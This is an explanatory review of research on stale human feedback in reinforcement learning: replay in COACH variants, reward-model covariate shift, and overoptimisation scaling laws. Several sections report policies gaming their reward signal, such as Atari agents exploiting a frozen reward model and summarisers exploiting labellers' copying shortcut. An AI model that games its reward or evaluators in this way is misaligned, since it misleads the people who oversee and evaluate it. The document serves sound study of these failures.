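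The second sum is the gradient of a constant, so it is zero and the old baseline disappears. If the action values haven't changed, replay gives the same average update in that state as fresh feedback would.

In the three-action example, the trainer gave the stored feedback when the learner chose the worst action 98% of the time, but the learner now chooses the best action 98% of the time. For a softmax policy, the average update depends on how far each action's feedback is from the average feedback, weighted by the current probabilities. The average feedback is 5.82.

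| Action | Current probability | Stored feedback | Stored feedback minus 5.82 | What a trainer would give now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.01 | −0.09 | −5.91 | −5.91 |
| Middle | 0.01 | +2.91 | −2.91 | −2.91 |
| Best | 0.98 | +5.91 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

The buffer contains praise for the middle action, but replaying all three pieces of feedback makes that action less probable, as it should.

If the buffer contains only the praise for the middle action, because the trainer never responded to the others in this state, nothing offsets the old baseline. With a learning rate of 0.1, replaying the +2.91 once lowers the best action's probability from 98% to 97%, whereas a live trainer would have criticised the middle action. Further replays do more damage, because the ratio gives the old praise more weight as the middle action becomes more likely. The best action's probability falls to 93% after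 the second replay, 59% after the third, and below 1% after the fourth.

Several features of Deep COACH make such a rapid collapse unlikely. Its learning rate was 0.00025, and a separate term in the update keeps the probabilities from becoming too uneven. A live trainer would also criticise the middle action when it reappeared. Deep COACH also always takes its most probable action, so with three actions to choose from, the recorded probability is at least one third and the ratio can't exceed 3.

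That last feature departs from the theory, because the importance ratio is correct only if the learner samples its actions from the recorded probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this, and accepted it because trainers found it hard to judge a learner that kept mixing its actions. But when the learner repeats its most probable action in a given state, the trainer cannot comment on the alternatives, so the feedback is less likely to cover every action.

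The baseline can also remain if trainers gave feedback on different actions at different times. Strong early praise for the middle action would then outweigh faint late praise for the best one, as with stored ratings of single responses. Coarse feedback causes a similar problem. Deep COACH trainers could give only +1 or −1, so a trainer watching the early policy would give +1 to both the middle and the best action, and no later subtraction could recover the difference between them.

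Old criticism is safer to replay than old praise, as long as the values of the actions stay fixed. As the policy improves, V rises, so every advantage falls. An action that was better than average may therefore stop being better than average, but one that was worse stays worse.

### When the old values are wrong too

The cancellation removes V_old but leaves Q_old, which depends on what the old policy would have done next. In the earlier maths example, training raised the model's success rate after making the substitution from 20% to 90%, and its success rate after taking the routine step from 50% to 60%.

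Suppose the model chooses each step half the time, both before and after this training. Its average success rate was 0.35 at first, so a trainer would have given the routine step +0.15 and the substitution −0.15. The average is now 0.75, and fresh feedback would be −0.15 for the routine step and +0.15 for the substitution. Replaying the old feedback on both steps therefore pushes the policy towards the routine step as hard as fresh feedback would push it away. The buffer is complete and the baseline cancels, but the old feedback rewards what is now the worse step and penalises the better one.

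Replay also affects which states the policy learns about. The policy gradient theorem weights states by how often the current policy visits them, but the buffer contains states that earlier policies visited. Deep COACH's ratio corrects for changes in how likely the policy is to choose an action in a given state, but not for changes in how often it visits that state.

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in Minecraft. In one task the learner had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to patrol the room's edge clockwise. Two of the paper's authors acted as trainers. Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. A linear version of the original COACH sometimes failed to reach the block and never learned a regular patrol.

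Late in the patrol task, the Deep COACH learner sometimes cut through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to small sets of updates from the replay buffer, and report that the learner almost always recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, sometimes lost behaviour permanently. One would expect Deep COACH's lapses from replaying outdated praise, but neural networks can also lose old skills when they train on accurate data, and the experiment didn't separate the two causes. It also didn't compare Deep COACH with and without replay or the importance ratio.

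Replay seems to have done more good than harm in these tasks. One reason may be that most of the early feedback in the gold-block task was negative, and criticism of walking the wrong way remains correct as the learner improves. The tasks were also short, so the oldest feedback was only 15 minutes old.

### What the convergence results cover

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* found a weakness in COACH unrelated to storage. The paper considers reward feedback, which is the immediate reward for an action; policy feedback, which is 1 if the action matches what the trainer wants and 0 if it doesn't; and advantage feedback, which COACH assumes.

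The original COACH doesn't discount feedback by the time since the start of an episode, so it behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1 even when the task's γ is lower. In the paper's five-state example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 immediately. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. With rewards as feedback, COACH would go left whatever the value of γ.

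The paper's abstract says that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but its section on advantage feedback says that, by MacGlashan and colleagues' argument, COACH should converge with such feedback. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the trainer does the discounting. An exact advantage already gives later rewards less weight, so COACH wouldn't be too far-sighted in the five-state example. It would still weight late decisions in an episode as heavily as early ones, which matters if the policy can't do well in every state at once.

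The paper proposes a variant, episodic COACH, which multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ^t. It also drops λ, so later feedback applies in full to every earlier decision in the episode. Under reward feedback, each decision then gets credit for all the discounted reward that follows, as in REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Under policy feedback, the learner can treat the ones and zeros as rewards, and the policy that collects the most reward is the one the trainer wants. Under advantage feedback, the advantages of later actions average zero, so on average each decision is credited only with its own advantage. The paper concludes that episodic COACH converges in all three cases.

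These proofs assume fresh feedback. The derivation treats the policy as fixed for a whole episode, although the algorithm updates it at every step. If old feedback were stored in a buffer and reused, a reward would still be correct after the policy changed, and so would a 1 or a 0 if the trainer's goal stayed the same. Advantage feedback could become outdated because it is defined relative to the current policy.

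True labels are still not enough if the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed an action, because that total depends on what the old policy did next. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, avoids this problem by adding its current estimate of future reward to each stored reward. This helps only if trainers give plain rewards, and the paper cites behavioural evidence from Ho and colleagues (2019) that they don't usually do that.

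### Whether corrections age differently from praise

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans is a different algorithm with the same acronym, COACH. Its trainers tell the learner how to change its actions, for example by steering further right or braking less, rather than rating them. As Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, the trainer signals +1, −1 or nothing for each dimension of the action. The algorithm multiplies the signal by a fixed step size e and moves the policy in that direction. A second model predicts the trainer's corrections from the state. When the trainer keeps correcting the same way, the prediction is strong and the policy takes larger steps, but when the corrections alternate, the steps become smaller.

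The neural-network version, D-COACH, replaces that model with a replay buffer. The buffer stores each state with a target, the action the learner took plus the correction. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, tested the buffer with a simulated teacher on a pole-balancing task and a car-racing game. D-COACH learned better with a buffer and 20% wrong corrections than with perfect corrections and no buffer. The buffer held only 200 corrections for the pole and 1,000 for the car, and new corrections replaced the oldest.

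The small size matters because stored targets go out of date. Suppose a car steers at 0.2 on a bend where 0.6 is ideal, and the trainer signals "further right". With a step size of 0.1, D-COACH stores a target of 0.3. If the car later steers at 0.5, replaying the correction pulls it back towards 0.3. The feedback is still true, since the car should steer further right than 0.2, but replaying it causes an error because D-COACH turned a direction into an exact target.

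Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) fix this in *From Action Labels to Sets* by storing each correction as a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, the set contains every action closer to the suggested one than to the one the robot took. The correction from 0.2 to 0.3 then means "anything above 0.25". Steering at 0.5 already satisfies this, so replaying the correction doesn't change the policy. If the car later overshoots to 0.7 and the trainer corrects it to 0.6, the second set is "anything below 0.65". Together the two corrections place the right action between 0.25 and 0.65, so the older one is still useful.

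Li and colleagues call their method CLIC. They compared it with D-COACH on four simulated robot tasks, using a scripted teacher that gave only the direction of each correction. They averaged the success rates over three runs:

| Task | D-COACH | CLIC, simple policy | CLIC, flexible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.520 | 0.733 | 0.853 |
| Square | 0.243 | 0.065 | 0.940 |
| Pick-Can | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
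| TwoArm-Lift | 0.115 | 0.920 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.652 | 0.933 |

The first two columns give the fairest comparison, because both methods use a simple policy that aims at one action per state. CLIC does better on three tasks and worse on one. Much of the advantage in the last column must come from the more flexible policy, but flexibility alone isn't enough when the teacher supplies only directions. Diffusion Policy, a flexible method that treats each target as exact, averaged 0.960 with correct actions from the teacher and 0.015 with only directions. Li and colleagues explain that exact targets mislead the policy once its own actions are better than the stored ones.

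Corrections therefore age differently from praise. A correction means that one action is better than another, and the buffer records both. But when an action is praised for being better than the learner's usual behaviour, the buffer doesn't record what that behaviour was. In this respect a correction is like a preference label, and Li and colleagues show that a special case of their method reduces to a standard loss for training on pairs.

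Corrections can still become wrong. CLIC's convergence argument requires every set to contain at least one of the best actions, and the variant whose sets were too narrow scored zero on all four tasks. The argument also assumes that the best actions in a state stay the same throughout training. For a car that has not yet learned to brake, the best line into a bend may be a cautious one, but a correction towards that line would no longer be good advice once the car can brake.

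*CueLearner* (2025) relies even more on old corrections. It collects relative feedback, such as "more to the left", while the learner acts entirely at random, and trains a model to predict the correction for any state and action. The model's predictions then replace the trainer's feedback and are used to adjust the actions of a policy that had not yet been trained when the feedback was given. Because the random actions span the range of possible actions, the model's training data includes some that a better policy will choose later. CueLearner stops the adjustments after a set number of episodes.

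## Why a reward model fitted to earlier outputs misjudges later ones

Deep COACH and D-COACH replay a trainer's feedback with the action that prompted it. A reward model must extrapolate from feedback on old outputs to new ones, which is harder. Statisticians call it covariate shift when a model's inputs change after fitting but the right answer for each input stays the same. In RLHF, the inputs are the policy's responses, which training is meant to change.

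### The best fit on the old outputs

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels of the old kind may not help. Call the policy whose outputs people judged policy 1, and a later version policy i. Let L₁(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from policy 1, and Lᵢ(θ) its average loss on pairs from policy i. Then:

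θ_old = the parameters that minimise L₁(θ)

θ_new = the parameters that minimise Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ(θ_old) ≥ Lᵢ(θ_new)

The inequality holds by definition, since no parameters do better on policy i than θ_new. As developers collect more labels on policy 1's outputs, the fitted reward model's parameters approach θ_old. If θ_old does worse than θ_new on policy i, these are the wrong parameters, and policy updates based on the resulting scores are generally wrong too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited old labels and unlimited training.

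The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters exactly reproduces people's true preferences. Because such a model can't be accurate on every output, it fits the outputs that were common in its training data at the expense of the rest.

The earlier example of summary length shows the effect in miniature. Let y be the length of a summary in units of twenty words, and suppose its true quality is 4y − y². Quality rises to a maximum of 4 at forty words and falls back to zero at eighty. The old policy writes summaries of up to twenty words, all lengths being equally likely, so y lies between 0 and 1. The reward model can represent only straight lines. The best line by least squares is:

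r(y) = 3y + 0.17

A reward model trained on choices between these summaries, if people chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, would have almost the same slope.

Take two summaries of lengths a and b, where b is the longer. Their difference in true quality is:

(4b − b²) − (4a − a²) = (b − a)(4 − a − b)

The longer summary is better whenever a + b is less than 4, meaning the two summaries total fewer than eighty words. Every pair from the old policy meets this condition, so the reward model ranks them all correctly. But it misranks every pair in which both summaries are longer than forty words. It predicts a quality of about 12 for an eighty-word summary, when the true quality is 0.

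The table follows a policy whose summaries get longer, again with all lengths in the range equally likely.

| Length of summaries, in words | Average true quality | Average predicted quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 100% |
| 20 to 40 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 100% |
| 30 to 50 | 3.92 | 6.17 | 50% |
| 40 to 60 | 3.67 | 7.67 | 0% |
| 60 to 80 | 1.67 | 10.67 | 0% |

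In the second row, the prediction is already one point too high, but a test of rankings would not detect the error. When the outputs are twenty words longer, the reward model ranks every pair backwards, even though all the old labels are still correct.

A straight line can work well for summaries of sixty to eighty words. The best line for that range is 12.17 − 3y, which slopes in the opposite direction from the line fitted to short summaries. Labels on short summaries would not produce this line, however many were collected.

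### When old labels would be enough

Training on the old labels would produce the right reward model if the model could represent the true reward and the old outputs covered the new ones well. Meeting only one of these conditions may not help.

A reward model flexible enough to represent 4y − y² can usually represent many other curves that match it on short summaries. One of them follows the true curve up to twenty words and then continues as the straight line 2y + 1. It gives an eighty-word summary a score of 9, and labels on short summaries can't show that this score is wrong. Restricting the reward model to quadratic curves would avoid this problem if labels were unlimited, because only one quadratic matches the true curve on short summaries. With a limited number of noisy labels, training might still produce 3.5y − 0.5y². That curve stays within 0.125 of the true curve on short summaries,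 but it peaks at seventy words, where the true quality is only 1.75.

Coverage alone isn't enough either. If one in every hundred old summaries had been sixty to eighty words long, the best-fitting straight line would still slope upwards, at about 1.4, and would misrank every pair of long summaries. The slope would stay positive until long summaries made up half the data.

In theory, language models meet the coverage condition because they give every possible response some probability, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. Their remedy of reweighting the old labels relies on this. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to appear in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. The inequality also doesn't measure the size of the gap. A very large reward model may match people's true preferences closely enough that misspecification matters little, and then the main problem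 is the shortage of labels on outputs like the new ones.

The paper illustrates the mechanism with a toy task in which an action is a point on a square and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was trained on pairs that the initial policy produced. Ackermann and colleagues then measured how often it agreed with the true reward on pairs from the current policy. Agreement fell quickly as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. Four hidden units can't represent a reward this uneven, so the task shows that misspecification can cause this failure, but not how often it does.

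### A frozen reward model in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a reward model that has worked well gets no further labels. They trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program chose between the clips according to the game's score, which the agent never saw. The program supplied up to 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest during training, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest play.

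The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. After 50 million steps, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although learning from a finished reward model should have been easier than learning from a half-trained one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their actual scores collapsed as their predicted reward rose, because they had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not.

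The frozen reward model had been trained on labels from a successful agent's progress from beginner to expert, so its data included plenty of good play. But the new agent played differently and reached situations that those labels did not cover. During the original training, the annotator could mark down a loophole as soon as the agent began to use it often. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance during that training too, especially with noisy labels, but found lasting exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

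The experiment tested one reward model per game and found large drops in performance in three of nine games, so a frozen reward model doesn't always fail. Those three games had been chosen because they are hard to explore. A new agent in such a game may be more likely to reach states the reward model wasn't trained on, though the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

### Overoptimisation curves

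A chatbot's answers have no true score like the one in an Atari game, and asking people to judge outputs throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each pair of responses sampled from a GPT-3 policy, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

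The gold reward model is fixed, and its score for a response does not depend on how the policy usually behaves. So when the proxy's score rises while the gold score falls, the proxy must be the cause.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO updates the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, and found that the gold score R followed a simple formula in each case:

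best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The constants α and β take different values for the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

best-of-n: d = α/(2β), R = α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1), R = βd

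Past the peak, the policy's gold-model score falls while its proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times. Beyond these points, the policy's gold-model score is lower than before optimisation.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It also predicted the results well when they later tried n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

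In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A policy trained against a larger proxy could therefore move further before its gold score began to fall, and that score reached a higher peak.

More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

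A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. On this evidence, a larger policy doesn't over-optimise a reward model sooner, although Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

They also considered whether noise in the proxy could explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise, picking the responses with the highest proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so the gold score rises less than the proxy's. But the gold score never falls if gold scores are normally distributed and the noise is independent of them and either normal or tightly bounded. The researchers therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and they too give answer length as an example. Their argument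 isn't conclusive, because noise with more extreme values could also produce a fall.

The results also cast doubt on how much the KL penalty protects a policy. The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

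### What later work has changed

The curves describe GPT-3 models from 2022, and later papers have extended and revised them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts, the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the policy still has to generalise from labelled pairs to unlabelled responses. Smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting for length did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only feature that misled the models.

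Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as picking the best item from a long list. If the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n). To pick it out, a developer needs comparisons that involve it. From M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain can be no more than:

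σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The policy can't make full use of the labels if K is too small, but if K is too large it keeps moving after the labels have stopped providing information, which risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats.

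Returns from additional labels therefore diminish quickly. With p at its maximum of 1 and K large enough not to matter, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% gain for 500 times the data.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy they found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, but tests with the two larger proxies and noise-free labels favoured √log M. The good fit from 600 comparisons upwards suggests that the threshold of about 2,000 in the older experiments may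 have been a feature of those models.

This work and the summary example make different assumptions about extrapolation. In the theory, the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another, so a reward model has no information about responses that nobody compared. A real reward model might generalise correctly and exceed the ceiling, or generalise wrongly and fall well short of it. In the experiments, the labelled pairs and the responses used for evaluation all came from a single fixed policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and with policy training to future work. Their rule therefore shows how far old labels can support selection among the old policy's outputs, but it is weaker evidence about a policy that has learned to write something new.

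### Accuracy on the policy's current outputs

A falling gold score shows that the policy has got worse, but not how often the reward model misranks what the policy now writes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured this directly on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used. It tracked the accuracy of proxy reward models built on the 1-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open family of language models. The two started with similar accuracy, but the smaller one's fell much faster as the policy trained. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies hold up better.

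However, accuracy is an imperfect guide to harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that the usual measure counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no damage to training and some even help. In the summary example, wrongly preferring a 44-word summary to a 38-word one reduces true quality by 0.03, while wrongly preferring 80 words to 60 reduces it by 3. The paper tested measures that account for the harm of each error. They usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. A developer who sees accuracy fall on current outputs has good reason to look more closely, but can't tell from that figure how much quality the policy will lose.

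Some rewards stay accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on tasks with an answer key. The reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The paper compared this judge with a more conventional one built on the same model. Calibration, which matches stated probabilities to actual success rates, used none of the policy's answers for either judge. Over 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the first judge's probabilities differed from the true success rates by 0.074 on average, against 0.141 for the conventional judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

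That result is a counterexample to the idea that a fixed reward must quickly fail, but the conditions were favourable. Training lasted only 100 steps. The policy was trained on groups of eight answers, and in 57% of them all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Those groups gave it almost nothing to learn from and little chance to exploit the judge. Checking whether an answer matches a key is also a narrower task than judging whether people would prefer it, and a new style of answer is less likely to change the verdict.

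### Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that scoring each response on its own makes a reward model depend on the policy that produced its training data. They propose a preference model that estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ given prompt x. They then train the policy to write responses that the model predicts people will prefer to those of any rival policy.

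The argument is clearest when people's preferences don't fit a single scale. Munos and colleagues describe a population divided into three groups that compare three responses, A, B and C. One group always prefers A to B, another B to C, and the last C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs and chooses between them at random. When the groups are equal in size, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three.

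No set of scores can reproduce this circle, so a Bradley-Terry reward model can only approximate it, and the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs people compare most often. The table gives these scores when the policy writes two of the responses equally often and the third rarely.

| Responses the policy usually writes | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
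| B and C | 0 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| C and A | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |

A reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs ranks A above B, and one fitted to the second policy's outputs ranks B above A, even though people's preferences haven't changed. This happens however much data is used. A preference model doesn't need to compromise, because it can store the three probabilities of two thirds separately, and the right probability for a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair comes up.

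Munos and colleagues therefore expect preference models to depend much less than reward models on the policy that produced the data. They suggest that developers who train in several cycles could keep updating one preference model with new data, but would have to retrain a reward model from scratch each time.

The difference disappears if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model can represent the true scores, because those scores give the best fit under any policy that can produce every response. The advantage of a preference model therefore depends on how far real preferences depart from a single scale.

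Munos and colleagues also note that their argument assumes a perfect preference model. With an approximate model or a finite amount of data, the estimates will be better for the kinds of pairs that the data contain. In the summary example, suppose a preference model learns from short summaries that the probability of preferring length y to length y′ is σ(3(y − y′)). Above forty words, it makes exactly the same mistakes as the straight-line reward model. Taking both responses as input removes the need to force circular preferences onto a scale, but it provides no information about summaries longer than any in the data. Partly for this reason, the paper's method keeps a KL penalty.

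The experiments in the paper don't test the claim about sensitivity. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the best version of the new method beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly because they relied on different learned models. A direct test would be to train a reward model and a preference model of the same size on the same early comparisons, then measure how well each predicts new human choices between a later policy's responses.

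## Experiments comparing feedback on current and earlier policies

Developers can tell from a falling accuracy score that a reward model is drifting, but they also need to know whether fresh labels would produce a better policy. Researchers have tested this by training policies on feedback of different ages and comparing the results. The effect of age is hard to isolate because later policies usually also write better outputs. In many of the experiments, a program or model did the labelling, so the judge stayed the same throughout.

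### Labels from an untrained policy

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one experiment they instead collected them all at the start, when the policy was still untrained. In both conditions a program compared the clips and marked the one that earned more of the task's true reward as preferred. They used 700 labels and averaged five runs for each robot task, and used about 5,500 labels and averaged three runs for each Atari game.

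The agents trained only on early labels did poorly. Their reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which could result in a volley that repeated the same moves forever.

A likely explanation is that an untrained Pong player misses most balls. The early clips would then show many lost points and few winning shots, so the reward model could learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good. The labels were correct, because they came from the game's score, but they didn't cover the situations that a competent player reaches.

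Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training rather than all at once. Their experiment is good evidence of this for policies trained from scratch. A language model can already write fluent text before anyone labels its outputs, so its early outputs are much more useful for training a reward model than those of an untrained policy. The experiment also doesn't show that old labels are useless alongside new ones. In the Atari games, the standard method kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones had enough weight.

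The runs with human labellers are weak evidence that timing also matters when people give the feedback. One contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the robot's progress became irregular. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of program-generated labels or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling may be one reason human labels sometimes did worse, since a burst of labels covers only the narrow range of situations the agent is in at the time. Other reasons they suggest are labelling errors and disagreements between contractors. Each human-labelled result came from a single run.

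### Fresh human labels for text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* made this comparison using human labellers. The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the offline condition, people judged only outputs from the original language model. In the online condition, they also judged outputs from the policy as it trained, and the researchers kept retraining the reward model. For each label, a person chose the best of four outputs.

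To test the finished models, the researchers had three people judge the models' outputs for each of 1,024 texts per task. The majority decided which model won.

| Task | Labels used by each model | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story positively | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
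| Summarise news (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives the online model's win rate on TL;DR as 71%, but its results give 64%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 64% figure is safer to use because the paper describes the test behind it.

With 1,024 texts, the sampling error in a win rate is only about three percentage points either way. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem, since the researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labels. On TL;DR, an online model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000. More labels of the same kind should not make a model worse, so luck in a single run can probably shift a win rate by ten points or more. Online collection had an advantage of 14 points on one dataset and 15 on the other, and this agreement makes pure luck less likely but doesn't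 rule it out.

ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, gives weaker support. On news articles the online model averaged 28.7 and the offline model 25.6, but on Reddit posts they scored 11.2 and 11.1. The researchers warn that the gap on news may be largely noise.

The labellers' preferences also need careful interpretation, because the researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The online models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, 71% of the time on the Reddit dataset TL;DR and 98% on news. Labellers preferred their output to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Online collection made quality control harder, and the researchers did not notice and correct the labellers' shortcut in time.

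Fresh labels give a policy more chances to learn what labellers reward, including the labellers' shortcuts. Labellers with the same instructions judged the final test, so a model that had learned those shortcuts would win there too. However, the online model's advantage was probably at least partly real. The researchers found that the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries, whereas the online model made only claims that the source supported in 26 of 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 29 of 30 summaries of news articles.

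### Weekly updates to a chat assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested fresh data on open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with language models of 52 billion parameters and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The comparisons came from three sources:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons |
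|---|---|
| "Base": the starting model, which had learned to imitate an assistant | 44,000 |
| "Rejection sampling": the best of several responses, usually 16, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 |
| "Online": a series of RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on data from all three sources to those trained without online data. But the policies with online data were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues controlled for these differences by training one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each source. They then used each reward model to train a policy, with the same settings for both. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model, so the improvement did not depend on having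 more labels.

The result could still depend on several things besides the age of the comparisons. The mixture contained better responses and came from more varied models. A third of it was rejection-sampled data, whose responses were selected for quality but still came from the starting model. The two policies also trained partly on different prompts, because the researchers took prompts from each set of comparisons. The crowdworkers changed during the project too. Bai and colleagues expect that the workers' quality improved, although experienced workers may also have steered conversations towards more esoteric subjects.

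The "online" label can mislead here as well, because Bai and colleagues trained a new policy each week on all the comparisons so far, instead of continuing to train one policy. The online responses therefore came from the new policy's predecessors. The researchers wanted to collect high-quality responses, which were scarce in the base data and which a well-trained policy would produce. The comparison supports collecting such responses, but it doesn't show that they had to be recent.

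Bai and colleagues also found that their final reward model correctly predicted held-out choices in 74% of base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online comparisons. The reward model had trained on all three sources, so this decline may not be reward-model drift. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even perfect scores would predict only 74% of choices between responses 1.05 points apart, and 67% of choices between responses 0.71 points apart. The reward model also had the fewest training examples from the online set.

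Drift did seem to affect the online policies in another way. During training, the reward model greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the policies. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues trace much of this gap to the conversations used for scoring. In training, the policy being scored added one response to a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared wrote all of the assistant's turns. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to those live conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' choices.

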